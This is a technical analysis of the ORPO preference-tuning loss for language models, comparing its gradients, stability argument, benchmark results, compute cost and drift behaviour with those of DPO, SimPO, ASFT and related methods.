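As the chosen response's likelihood P_w approaches 1, its weight stays finite because δ shrinks at the same rate as the divisor 1 − P_w. This weight approaches the odds of the rejected response, which equal 1 when P_l is 0.5. The rejected response's weight approaches zero.

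When the model is nearly certain of the rejected response, δ approaches 1 and does not offset the division by 1 − P_l, so the rejected response's weight grows without bound. At P_l = 0.95, P_w = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, that weight is 1.9, compared with a total of 1.19 for the chosen response. P_l could be this high for a rejected answer that mostly copies a passage from the prompt.

∇log P shrinks as P grows, which offsets the large weight. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p, and dividing by 1 − p gives exactly 1. For a longer response, the derivatives of the log odds with respect to the scores of the response's own tokens sum to the average of 1 − p over the tokens, divided by 1 − P. This sum can't exceed 1, because a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean, so the penalty on the scores stays finite.

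Using odds keeps that penalty from fading. Suppose every token of the rejected response has a probability of 0.95 and the chosen response has P = 0.5, as in the last row of the table. The sum of derivatives is then 0.66 × 0.05, or 0.03, under the probability-ratio loss and 19 × 0.05, or 0.95, under ORPO. ORPO's preference term can therefore still lower the probability of a bad answer that the model already gives with confidence, while a probability-ratio loss has little effect on it. This is an argument for using odds, although it concerns an unusual kind of pair.

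### ASFT: treating the responses separately

Each of ORPO's weights depends on the likelihood of both responses. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, proposed a one-stage loss without this dependence. The name stands for aligned supervised fine-tuning. Of the three parts into which ORPO's preference term splits, ASFT keeps −log P_w and −log(1 − P_l) and drops the third, which couples the two responses. With the supervised term included, the full loss is

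L_ASFT = −(1 + λ) · log P_w − λ · log(1 − P_l)

Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the preference part is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification, with the chosen response labeled 1 and the rejected one 0. They call such losses pointwise, and use "pairwise" for losses that depend on a difference between two scores, such as ORPO and DPO.

With P averaged over tokens as in ORPO, the preference part of ASFT gives the chosen response a weight of 1 and the rejected response a weight equal to its odds. In the worked example these are 1 and 0.99, close to ORPO's 0.99 and 0.78. The losses differ more on other pairs:

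- When P is 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, ORPO's weights fall to 0.12 and 0.01. ASFT's are still 1 and 0.11, so it continues to raise a chosen response that is already far ahead.
- When P is 0.05 and 0.04, ORPO's weights are 0.47 and 0.46, while ASFT's are 1 and 0.04. ASFT hardly penalizes a rejected response that the model finds unlikely, even if the chosen response is barely ahead of it.

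The coupling part is the logarithm of the probability that exactly one of two coins lands heads, where the coins have heads probabilities P_w and P_l. It is therefore never positive, and ORPO's loss can never exceed ASFT's for the same λ. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that minimizing ASFT automatically minimizes ORPO. This holds for the preference terms in the limit where both reach zero, but before then, lowering ASFT's term can raise ORPO's. If P_w goes from 0.1 to 0.6 and P_l from 0.01 to 0.5, ASFT's preference term falls from 2.31 to 1.20, while ORPO's rises from 0.09 to 0.51. ORPO's term rises because the odds of the chosen response fall relative to those of the rejected one, even though the chosen response becomes much more likely.

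Wang and colleagues think that every loss based on the Bradley–Terry model lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's, and they designed ASFT to correct this. Their argument comes from *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024). Let x₁ be the chosen response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ the same ratio for the rejected response. Feng and colleagues find that the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to x₁ is x₂/x₁ times as large as the derivative with respect to x₂. Training is supposed to make x₁ larger than x₂, which shrinks x₂/x₁, so they conclude that DPO's gradient acts more and more on the rejected response.

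The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Training changes x₁ and x₂ only by adjusting the model's parameters. DPO's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities, log x₁ and log x₂, are equal and opposite. The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are imbalanced because an absolute change of 0.01 is a bigger proportional change for a small number than for a large one. If a step raises log x₁ and lowers log x₂ by the same small amount, x₁ changes more than x₂ whenever x₁ is larger.

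The claim that all Bradley–Terry losses favor lowering the rejected response over raising the chosen one fails even by its own measure, the derivatives with respect to the likelihoods. In the worked example, ORPO's derivatives are 1.64 for the chosen response and 1.56 for the rejected one, so ORPO slightly favors raising the chosen response. ASFT's are 1.65 and 1.99, so ASFT favors lowering the rejected response on this pair.

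### Why both responses can move in the same direction

DPO often makes the chosen response less likely, which Feng and colleagues tried to explain. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives a better explanation, called gradient entanglement. Both responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response also affects the probability of the chosen one.

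Write g_w and g_l for ∇log P_w and ∇log P_l, and d_w and d_l for the total weights that a loss gives them. A small step with learning rate η then has approximately these effects:

change in log P_w ≈ η · ( d_w·‖g_w‖² − d_l·⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

change in log P_l ≈ η · ( d_w·⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − d_l·‖g_l‖² )

‖g‖ is the length of a gradient vector, and ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly similar directions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same equations in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* and call the two terms in the chosen response's equation self-reinforcement and coupling drag.

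DPO and other losses with equal weights always widen the gap between the responses, unless the two gradients are identical. The chosen response can rise while the rejected one falls, both can rise with the chosen one rising more, or both can fall with the rejected one falling further. Both fall when the inner product of the gradients is larger than ‖g_w‖². This requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues found is often the case.

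The inner product tends to be large because the two responses share so much text. Yuan and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in a longer shared phrase. The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for shared words were often nearly parallel. However, the equations are only a rough guide, because the inner product the researchers measured in the two-word and longer cases was too small to predict the fall they observed. They suggest that the small-step approximation may be too loose.

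A supervised term increases d_w and leaves d_l unchanged. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this makes the chosen response's probability more likely to rise and the rejected response's less likely to fall, because raising the probability of the chosen response also raises that of similar responses. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall. Under CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPOP, which all include a term that supports the chosen response, the chosen response's log-probability rose consistently.

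Yuan and colleagues mention ORPO as a margin-based loss but don't analyze it or train with it, and Chen and colleagues don't derive weights for it. The most similar loss in both papers is CPO, which gives the chosen and rejected responses equal preference weights and then adds a constant to the chosen response's weight. ORPO fits the same equations, with d_w = 1 + λ·a_w and d_l = λ·a_l.

The table gives the changes, in units of η·‖g_w‖², for the likelihoods from the worked example when the rejected response's gradient is 2.5 times as long as the chosen one's and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.5. The values 2.5 and 0.5 are invented for illustration.

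| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +1.00 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | +1.00 | +0.89 | +0.11 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.5 | +1.01 | −0.55 | +1.56 |
| ORPO, λ = 1.0 | +1.02 | −2.35 | +3.38 |
| Probability ratio only | −0.11 | −2.25 | +2.14 |

In the table, SFT alone raises the rejected response more than the chosen one. At λ = 0.1, ORPO still raises both, but it raises the chosen response more and cuts the rejected response's rise from 1.25 to 0.89. At λ = 0.5, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern at these two weights when they trained Mistral 7B.

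The table does not reproduce the ORPO paper's result at λ = 1.0, where the chosen responses also became less likely. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly may partly explain this. With the two likelihoods swapped, d_w is 2.21 and d_l is 1.55 at λ = 1.0, and raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the chosen response less likely. Updates on other pairs also matter, because one prompt's rejected response can resemble another's chosen response. Equations for a single pair leave out this effect.

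The two gradients are also entangled in ASFT. Its two weights are independent, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by a disentangled loss, but the inner product still appears in both equations. The chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the ratio d_w/d_l falls within a certain range, which is 1.25 to 5 for the gradients assumed in the table. Chen and colleagues call this condition the disentanglement band and propose rescaling the two gradients during training to satisfy it. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its length.

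In ORPO, λ controls the ratio of the chosen response's gradient weight to the rejected response's. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowers this ratio from 14 to 2.6 in the worked example, but no value of λ can bring it below 1.28, the ratio of a_w to a_l. More generally, ORPO gives the chosen response the larger weight as long as it has the higher per-token likelihood. The chosen response's likelihood can still fall if the rejected response's gradient is large enough.

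## Whether odds work better than probabilities

ORPO could have kept its supervised term and compared the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses directly, as log P_w − log P_l. Hong and colleagues rejected this version, arguing that a probability-ratio loss pushes the likelihood of rejected responses down too far while a model is still learning the task, and that odds avoid this problem.

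### The argument from stability

The argument has four steps:

1. For any two likelihoods, the log odds ratio is further from zero than the log probability ratio.
2. Both losses put their ratio through the same function, −log σ, so a smaller difference between the likelihoods is enough to make the odds-ratio loss small.
3. Training with odds therefore lowers the rejected responses less.
4. A model that has not yet adapted to the task is then less likely to degenerate.

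Hong's blog post, *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, adds that this matters more in one-stage training because there is no reference model to "keep the center point".

The log odds ratio equals the log probability ratio plus log((1 − P_l)/(1 − P_w)), and the two parts always have the same sign. To show how much the two ratios differ, Hong and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and treated each pair as two likelihoods. They plotted both ratios, along with the log probability ratio multiplied by β = 0.2.

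The negative logarithm of a uniform number between 0 and 1 has an exponential distribution with variance 1, so the difference between two independent values has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The log odds of a uniform number have a logistic distribution with variance π²/3, so the difference between two independent values has variance 2π²/3 and standard deviation of about 2.57.

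| Quantity | Standard deviation | Share of pairs above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds ratio | π√(2/3) ≈ 2.57 | 21% |
| Log probability ratio | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 7% |
| Log probability ratio × 0.2 | 0.2√2 ≈ 0.28 | 0.002% |

The loss is 0.13 at a value of 2 and 0.69 for a tie. The next table shows how low the rejected response's likelihood must fall for each loss to reach 0.13.

| P chosen | P rejected, odds ratio | P rejected, probability ratio |
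|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| 0.3 | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.081 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The second step is therefore also correct, but the benefit of using odds is large at a likelihood of 0.9 and negligible at 0.05. A model gives its responses lower likelihoods before it has adapted to the task, so odds make the least difference at the stage of training for which Hong and colleagues recommend them.

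### Why a smaller contrast need not mean a weaker push

The third step is harder to defend. Neither loss ever reaches zero, so training doesn't stop once the responses' likelihoods are far enough apart, and the outcome depends on how strongly each update pushes them. In the worked example, with likelihoods of 0.607 and 0.497, the odds-ratio loss pushes the rejected response's likelihood down about 1.7 times as strongly as the probability-ratio loss.

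If the chosen response stays at 0.6, the odds-ratio loss pushes the rejected response down harder than the probability-ratio loss does until the rejected response's likelihood falls to about 0.32. Below that, when the two responses are already well separated, it pushes more gently. When the rejected response is at 0.018, for example, the weights are 0.012 for the odds ratio and 0.029 for the probability ratio.

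Independent uniform draws also poorly represent the likelihoods of real response pairs, because they often produce values such as 0.9 and 0.1, which should rarely occur together in practice. A per-token likelihood averages over a whole response, often hundreds of tokens, which evens out most of the variation. The two responses also answer the same prompt, and in the pilot experiment on OPT-350M their log-probabilities rose together.

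If both likelihoods instead fall between 0.3 and 0.6, the standard deviations are 0.50 for the log odds ratio and 0.28 for the log probability ratio, and no pair reaches 2 on either measure. Both losses stay in the range where the logistic function is nearly straight, and they differ mostly by a constant factor of about 1.8.

A probability-ratio loss can get the same factor by adjusting β. With β = 1.81, its standard deviation on the uniform pairs is also 2.57. On the worked example, it gives each response a weight of 0.74, while ORPO gives 0.99 to the chosen response and 0.78 to the rejected one. At λ = 0.1, the difference on the chosen response is only 0.025, which is tiny next to the supervised term's weight of 1. However, no single β reproduces the odds ratio everywhere. In particular, none keeps up the penalty on a rejected response that the model already predicts with confidence, as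 the odds ratio does.

Hong and colleagues included β = 0.2 because earlier methods multiply the probability ratio by a small β. But DPO applies its β to log-probabilities summed over the whole response. For a 200-token response, a β of 0.1 on the sum is the same as a β of 20 on the average. The narrow distribution in the simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.28, therefore doesn't represent DPO.

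The argument about the missing reference model has a similar weakness, because the odds ratio has no fixed reference point either. ORPO relies on its supervised term to keep the chosen response likely, and that term would have the same effect alongside a probability ratio.

### The training ablation

Hong and colleagues also trained one model with each ratio on UltraFeedback, using the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected responses quickly fell below −4, or a per-token likelihood under 2%. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit.

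This partly supports their worry. The rejected responses in UltraFeedback come from chat models and are mostly ordinary, fluent text, so a model that assigns them such low probability may well have become worse at writing in general. The result also fits the gradient weights, which are larger for the probability ratio than for the odds ratio once the gap is wide.

The ablation can't separate the effect of using odds from the effect of poorly matched hyperparameters, because the same λ and learning rate produce updates of different strength under the two losses. A lower λ might have kept the probability ratio from making the rejected responses so unlikely. In Hong and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, changing λ alone determined whether ORPO made the rejected responses less likely.

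It also tracks log-probabilities rather than answer quality, so it doesn't test the fourth step. To test that step, Hong and colleagues would have had to tune each loss separately and compare the models' answers.

### Scaling the odds ratio with β

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a tuned comparison, although under different conditions. They first trained every model with SFT and then applied each preference loss without a supervised term. DPO and most of its relatives have a β to tune, so they added one to ORPO:

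L = −log σ( β · log odds ratio )

Setting β to 1 gives ORPO's original preference term. A smaller β makes the loss flatten later, so pairs the model already ranks correctly keep more influence. When the odds ratio is 19, the factor δ in the gradient is 0.05 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 0.5 and 0.36 at β = 0.2. β also multiplies the whole gradient, but the researchers used Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels constant factors by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradient.

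The best β for ORPO was below 1 in all six setups tested. The table compares it with the best β for SimPO, which uses a probability ratio of average log-probabilities and also requires the chosen response to lead by a set margin.

| Model and task | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summarization | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.5 | 1.0 |
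| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.001 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.005 | 20 |

These values fit poorly with the stability argument, which treats the wide spread of the log odds ratio as an advantage. Multiplying the log odds ratio by 0.5 reduces its standard deviation in the simulation from 2.57 to 1.28, slightly less than that of the plain probability ratio. So after SFT, ORPO worked best when its loss required a larger contrast between the responses.

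On UltraFeedback, SimPO's best β was about three to five times ORPO's on two of the models and twice as large on the third. Roughly this gap would be expected if odds mainly stretch the probability ratio. The gap on mathematics is thousands of times too large for that explanation.

Tuning β raised ORPO's length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.79% to 28.25% with Llama 3.1 8B. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, ORPO's win rate with Llama 3.2 3B rose by 7.0 points to 90.2%, based on GPT-4o's comparisons with the reference summaries for 500 posts.

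The first of these gains comes from a single training run. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried six values of β with four learning rates and reported the best result. ORPO's top three runs averaged 25.67%, so the second and third averaged 24.38%. That average is below the score of the best run at β = 1, so only one of the 24 runs beat that score. The gain is large compared with the benchmark's standard error of 0.7 points, but the standard error doesn't account for selecting the best of many runs, so a developer who copies β = 0.5 can't count on gaining 3.46 points.

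### Odds and probabilities after tuning

The table shows each method's best result. For the UltraFeedback tests, the models first went through SFT on UltraChat. The mathematics column shows the average success rate on six sets of problems with checkable answers, so it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. IPO resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO use the same ratio to a reference model as DPO, but like ASFT they are pointwise losses, with separate terms for the two responses.

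| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | LC win rate, Llama 3B | LC win rate, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6% | 5.02% | 10.27% | 2.6% | 0.2399 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.43% | 26.82% | 19.0% | 0.3278 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.24% | 28.18% | 19.1% | 0.3227 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.56% | 27.65% | 21.5% | 0.3148 |
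| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.67% | 28.25% | 20.9% | 0.3277 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.36% | 23.15% | 17.3% | 0.3081 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.33% | 23.21% | 15.1% | 0.3079 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.62% | 23.19% | 15.2% | 0.3097 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.63% | 20.82% | 13.5% | 0.3078 |

ORPO and DPO scored about the same. With Qwen2.5 14B, their mathematics scores differed by 0.0001, far less than the variation between random seeds. With Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found ORPO ahead by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. ORPO's lead in raw win rate was larger, 28.59% to 23.69%, so correcting for length removed much of it. DPO had the higher average over each method's top three runs, 26.16% to 25.67%.

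The results for Mistral 7B were similar. IPO had the highest LC win rate, 24.52%, and SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score, 22.3%. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. Cal-DPO, a pointwise method, had an LC win rate of 22.48%, so ORPO and DPO, which are both pairwise, must have had LC win rates between 22.48% and 24.52%.

SimPO is a better comparison than DPO for isolating the effect of odds, because DPO also differs from ORPO in using a reference model and in summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them. ORPO did better than SimPO on mathematics, with 0.2966 against 0.2892 at 7B and 0.3277 against 0.3148 at 14B. SimPO did better on summarization and on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two methods' LC win rates were within a point of each other with the two Llama models.

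SimPO's extra margin and unequal tuning both complicate this comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried SimPO with seven values of β at one learning rate, but tried 24 settings for ORPO, giving ORPO more chances at a high score. The mathematics results allow for a modest advantage from odds, but the results as a whole don't show a consistent one.

A further experiment suggests that the exact transformation a loss applies to the likelihood matters little. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the score from AlphaPO, another preference method, which replaces log P with (1 − P^−α)/α. Relative to log P, this score changes fastest at low likelihoods, whereas the log odds change fastest at high ones. With a pairwise loss and α = 2, a 7B model trained with the AlphaPO score reached 0.2945 on mathematics, close to ORPO's 0.2966. At 14B the gap was somewhat larger, with 0.3158 against ORPO's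 0.3277.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses was much clearer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods averaged 5.13 points more than the four pointwise ones on the LC win rate and 4.85 points more on Arena-Hard. A permutation test by Gorbatovski and colleagues gave p = 0.014, or 1 in 70, the lowest possible value because there are only 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four.

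The choice between odds and a ratio to the reference model had no such effect. ORPO's length-controlled win rate was 0.7 points above the average of the other pairwise methods, while ASFT, which also uses odds, scored 2.4 points below the average of the other pointwise methods.

Pairwise methods did not have a clear advantage everywhere. Their lead in length-controlled win rate was only 0.49 points with Llama 3.2 3B, and the pointwise method APO-Zero had the best result on summarization. On mathematics, the results of pairwise and pointwise methods overlapped at 7B but separated at 14B.

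Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between prompts. Suppose a prompt asks the model to copy a passage and fix one typo. Both responses repeat nearly the whole passage, so both might have a per-token likelihood of 0.95, even though only one fixes the typo correctly. ORPO's preference term then pushes the two log odds apart with equal force. ASFT pushes the rejected response's log odds down 19 times as hard as it pushes the chosen one's up, so it mainly lowers the scores for this prompt overall. The researchers think this uses up capacity the model could use to tell better answers from worse ones. A small model facing a hard task has little capacity to use with either method, while an easy task leaves enough for both lowering scores and telling answers apart, which would explain why the gap appears only at intermediate difficulty.

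They tested the idea on artificial data with 2,000 prompts, each with two responses of known quality. In one version they added 0.9 to both scores for about half of the prompts, which did not change the order of the responses. They then trained very small neural networks to rank the responses and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Without the shift, all the losses performed equally well. With the shift, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units, but the difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than four.

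This makes the explanation plausible, although such small networks may not behave like language models with billions of parameters. The experiment also can't help decide whether odds work better than probabilities, because it gives each response a single abstract score, which makes DPO, SimPO and ORPO the same loss.

The choice of score can still matter. The researchers also tried a score from a variant of DPO, which divides the reference model's probability by the trained model's. With a pairwise loss, it reached 0.2839 on mathematics at 14B, 0.044 below ordinary DPO. The average gap between the four pairwise and four pointwise methods in the table was 0.015. Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than the choice between odds and DPO's ratio, but a poor score can reduce performance more than a pointwise loss does.

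### Models with little or no SFT

The tuned comparison does not settle Hong and colleagues' original claim that odds are the better choice for a model learning the task and the preference together. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the scores after a separate SFT run, when the danger of degeneration should be smaller. Their one-stage runs included only ORPO and ASFT, both of which use odds. A direct test would start from a base model, add the same supervised term to an odds ratio and a probability ratio, and tune λ, β and the learning rate separately for each.

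The closest evidence comes from models with very little SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of their UltraChat data and then applied each preference loss. With 1% to 5% of the data, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 dialogues, DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, ORPO and SimPO also did worse than ASFT.

If using odds protected poorly adapted models, ORPO should have done well here. But these runs had no supervised term during preference training and used the settings that worked best after full SFT, so ORPO's original loss might have behaved differently. The two leading methods both use a reference model, which limits how far a poorly trained model can drift. This limit seems to have helped more than odds did in these runs.

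## Training without a reference model: savings and risks

At each training step, ORPO runs only the model being trained, whereas DPO also runs a frozen reference model. Hong and colleagues claim that this saves memory, since ORPO doesn't need to hold a reference model, and reduces the forward passes per batch from four to two, one for the chosen responses and one for the rejected ones.

### The saving per training step

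ORPO runs half as many forward passes as DPO but saves only about a quarter of the computation, because both methods also need a backward pass through the model in training to compute the gradient. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass on one response takes 1 unit, ORPO uses 6 units on a pair of responses and DPO uses 8. Many developers use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass. This raises the totals to 8 and 10 units and reduces ORPO's saving to about a fifth.

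Removing the reference model saves a limited amount of memory because that model needs only its weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter in a 16-bit format. The model being trained also needs gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which bring its total to about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup, plus memory for the intermediate results used in the backward pass.

Hong and colleagues counted passes but did not measure time or memory. The closest measurement is for SimPO, which runs the same passes as ORPO. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs and found that SimPO took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) reports peak memory per GPU in this setting as 77 GB for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO. ORPO should save about as much,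 since computing the odds from the average log-probabilities takes almost no time.

DPO can save this memory too. Because the reference model never changes, developers can run it over the dataset once, store its log-probabilities and unload it before training. They need to store only two numbers per pair, or about half a megabyte for the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, used this method to train a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO, and also ran the chosen and rejected responses separately to save more memory. In a test on Llama 3.1, training losses were nearly identical with and without these two changes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can match SimPO's memory use this way, but say that doing so isn't standard practice.

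Low-rank adapters (LoRA) offer another way to avoid keeping a second copy of the model. Developers freeze the model's weights and train small matrices, whose output is added to that of the frozen layers. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, which can serve as the reference. If an earlier adapter holds the results of SFT, developers must merge it into the weights or keep it active, because otherwise the reference would be the base model. Using LoRA this way removes nearly all the extra memory for weights but not the two extra forward passes.

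### The cost of the whole pipeline

The number of epochs can affect total training compute more than the compute per step does. Hong and colleagues trained their DPO models with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, although the first or second DPO checkpoint was usually the best. They set ORPO to run for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss for Phi-2, Llama-2 and the OPT models. They describe the two Mistral models as trained for a single epoch.

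The table applies the compute figures above to one preference pair with responses of equal length, assuming no gradient checkpointing. The SFT stage uses only the chosen response.

| Training | Cost per pair |
|---|---|
| ORPO, 1 epoch | 6 |
| ORPO, 2 epochs | 12 |
| ORPO, 10 epochs | 60 |
| SFT, 1 epoch, then DPO, 1 epoch | 11 |
| SFT, 1 epoch, then DPO, 3 epochs | 27 |
| The same, with stored reference log-probabilities | 23 |

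One epoch of ORPO clearly takes the least compute, but ten epochs take more than twice as much as the two-stage training that Hong and colleagues compared with ORPO. In the one-stage runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO did best after two epochs, which took slightly more compute than one epoch each of SFT and DPO.

Tuning reduces ORPO's advantage further. Suppose a developer tries 24 settings for one epoch each. ORPO starts from the base model every time and uses 144 units of compute per pair in total. The DPO runs can all share one SFT model, so they use 195. If they also share the stored reference log-probabilities, the total falls to 149, only 3% more than ORPO. Tuning can easily take up most of the compute. A single run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, but all their experiments together used about 651 GPU-days.

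ORPO saves more compute when it replaces SFT on a separate dataset. The usual SFT stage on UltraChat uses 207,865 dialogues. Even if each were only as long as one UltraFeedback response, training on them would take about five times as much compute as the reference model's forward passes in one epoch of DPO. However, a two-stage pipeline can use less SFT data. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that training on 10% of UltraChat gave at least 95% of the performance they got with the full set.

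*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three epochs of SFT take 11.0 hours and three epochs of DPO take 32.6 hours when training with LoRA on one H100 GPU. If removing the reference passes saves 20%, as it did for SimPO, three epochs of ORPO would take about 26 hours, compared with 43.6 hours for SFT and DPO together. Most of that saving would come from skipping SFT.

The pipelines can also differ in how developers get the preference pairs. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of training models to detect software vulnerabilities, generated eight responses per prompt from the SFT model and had a judge sort them into pairs for DPO. ORPO has no SFT model to sample from, so its pairs typically come from a stronger teacher model. This avoids a round of generation with the developer's own model, but that model then learns from answers it might not have written.

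### What limits drift

A reference model also limits how far training moves the model. The usual measure of drift from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)) over responses y sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models are identical. DPO comes from an objective that penalizes this divergence. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), lists DPO's regularization as an implicit KL penalty and ORPO's as "SFT + odds".

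The argument for ORPO is that its supervised term keeps the model from drifting too far, because the supervised loss rises whenever the chosen responses become less likely. This safeguard can fail when λ is too high, as it did for Mistral 7B at λ = 1.0.

ORPO's supervised term trains the model to match the chosen responses in the dataset rather than to stay close to its own earlier behavior. Minimizing the supervised loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the distribution of chosen responses to the model's distribution, and the starting model's probabilities don't appear in that loss. If the chosen responses are all short and cheerful, the supervised term pushes the model toward short, cheerful responses, however it wrote before.

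Training without a reference model is mostly an advantage for a base model, because the purpose of training is to stop it from merely continuing text. It is a bigger concern when a developer applies ORPO to a finished chat model whose behavior is worth preserving. DPO protects that behavior only partially, because it compares the trained model with the reference only on the responses in the dataset. A model trained on English pairs could get worse at Finnish without any direct effect on the loss.

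β also affects the two losses differently. In DPO, every pair starts with a score difference of zero, so at high β a small change is enough to satisfy the loss, and the model stays close to the reference. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used the odds term alone after SFT, the divergence did not start near zero even at high β, because the log odds ratio starts at a different value for each pair. If it starts at −0.45 for a wrongly ranked pair, training must raise it by more than 0.45 to correct the ranking, whatever the value of β.

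One-stage ORPO also needs a higher learning rate. Its best rate in the same study was 10⁻⁵, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ when the odds term was applied after SFT. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's divergence stayed fairly small without any penalty, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of language models. At least the low learning rate doesn't apply to one-stage ORPO. Meng and colleagues also warn that a loss without a reference could in principle reach a low value while the model degenerates, although they didn't see this in well-tuned runs.

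Greater divergence is not necessarily harmful. In one of Meng and colleagues' settings, lower values of β increased the divergence and improved the answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference model were generally more stable across settings, but their best results were no better. On Llama 3.1 8B, the length-controlled win rates of ORPO's three best runs had a standard deviation of 2.28 points, compared with 0.73 for DPO. SimPO also has no reference model, and its standard deviation was 0.65, so the lack of a reference can't fully explain ORPO's greater variation, though the researchers tried fewer learning rates for SimPO.

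### Forgetting and transfer to other tasks

Recent studies of forgetting give some reason to doubt that a supervised term protects existing abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) adapted instruction-tuned models to new domains with either SFT or DPO, and DPO caused substantially less forgetting under matched training conditions. The study did not include ORPO, but ORPO's supervised term is the same loss as SFT and usually supplies most of the gradient. Adapting a chat model with ORPO will therefore probably cause forgetting closer to that of SFT than to that of DPO. The comparison matters less for a base model, because the two-stage pipeline also includes SFT.

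However, removing the reference model doesn't by itself cause more drift. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked how training changes the stances that models express, found smaller changes under reference-free SimPO than under DPO. When the preferred stance conflicted with the SFT model's, DPO moved the model only part of the way, which is consistent with the reference acting as an anchor. But when the SFT model already leaned toward the preferred stance, DPO strengthened that leaning.

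Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested ORPO in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, but they measured transfer to a new domain rather than forgetting. They trained base models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles, using GPT-5-nano to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. The first two columns below give win rates for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate experiment, they trained OLMo 3 7B on safety preferences about cybercrime and tested it on cybercrime and on violence and physical harm. The last two columns give the share of its answers that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag.

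| Model | Reddit summaries | News summaries | Cybercrime | Violence and physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 16.0% | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| One-stage ORPO | 64.2% | 47.6% | 47.0% | 42.7% |

The summarization results show that ORPO can teach a skill that carries over to different text. Adding a separate SFT stage on the Reddit data before ORPO made this transfer worse, lowering the win rate on news to 35.3%.

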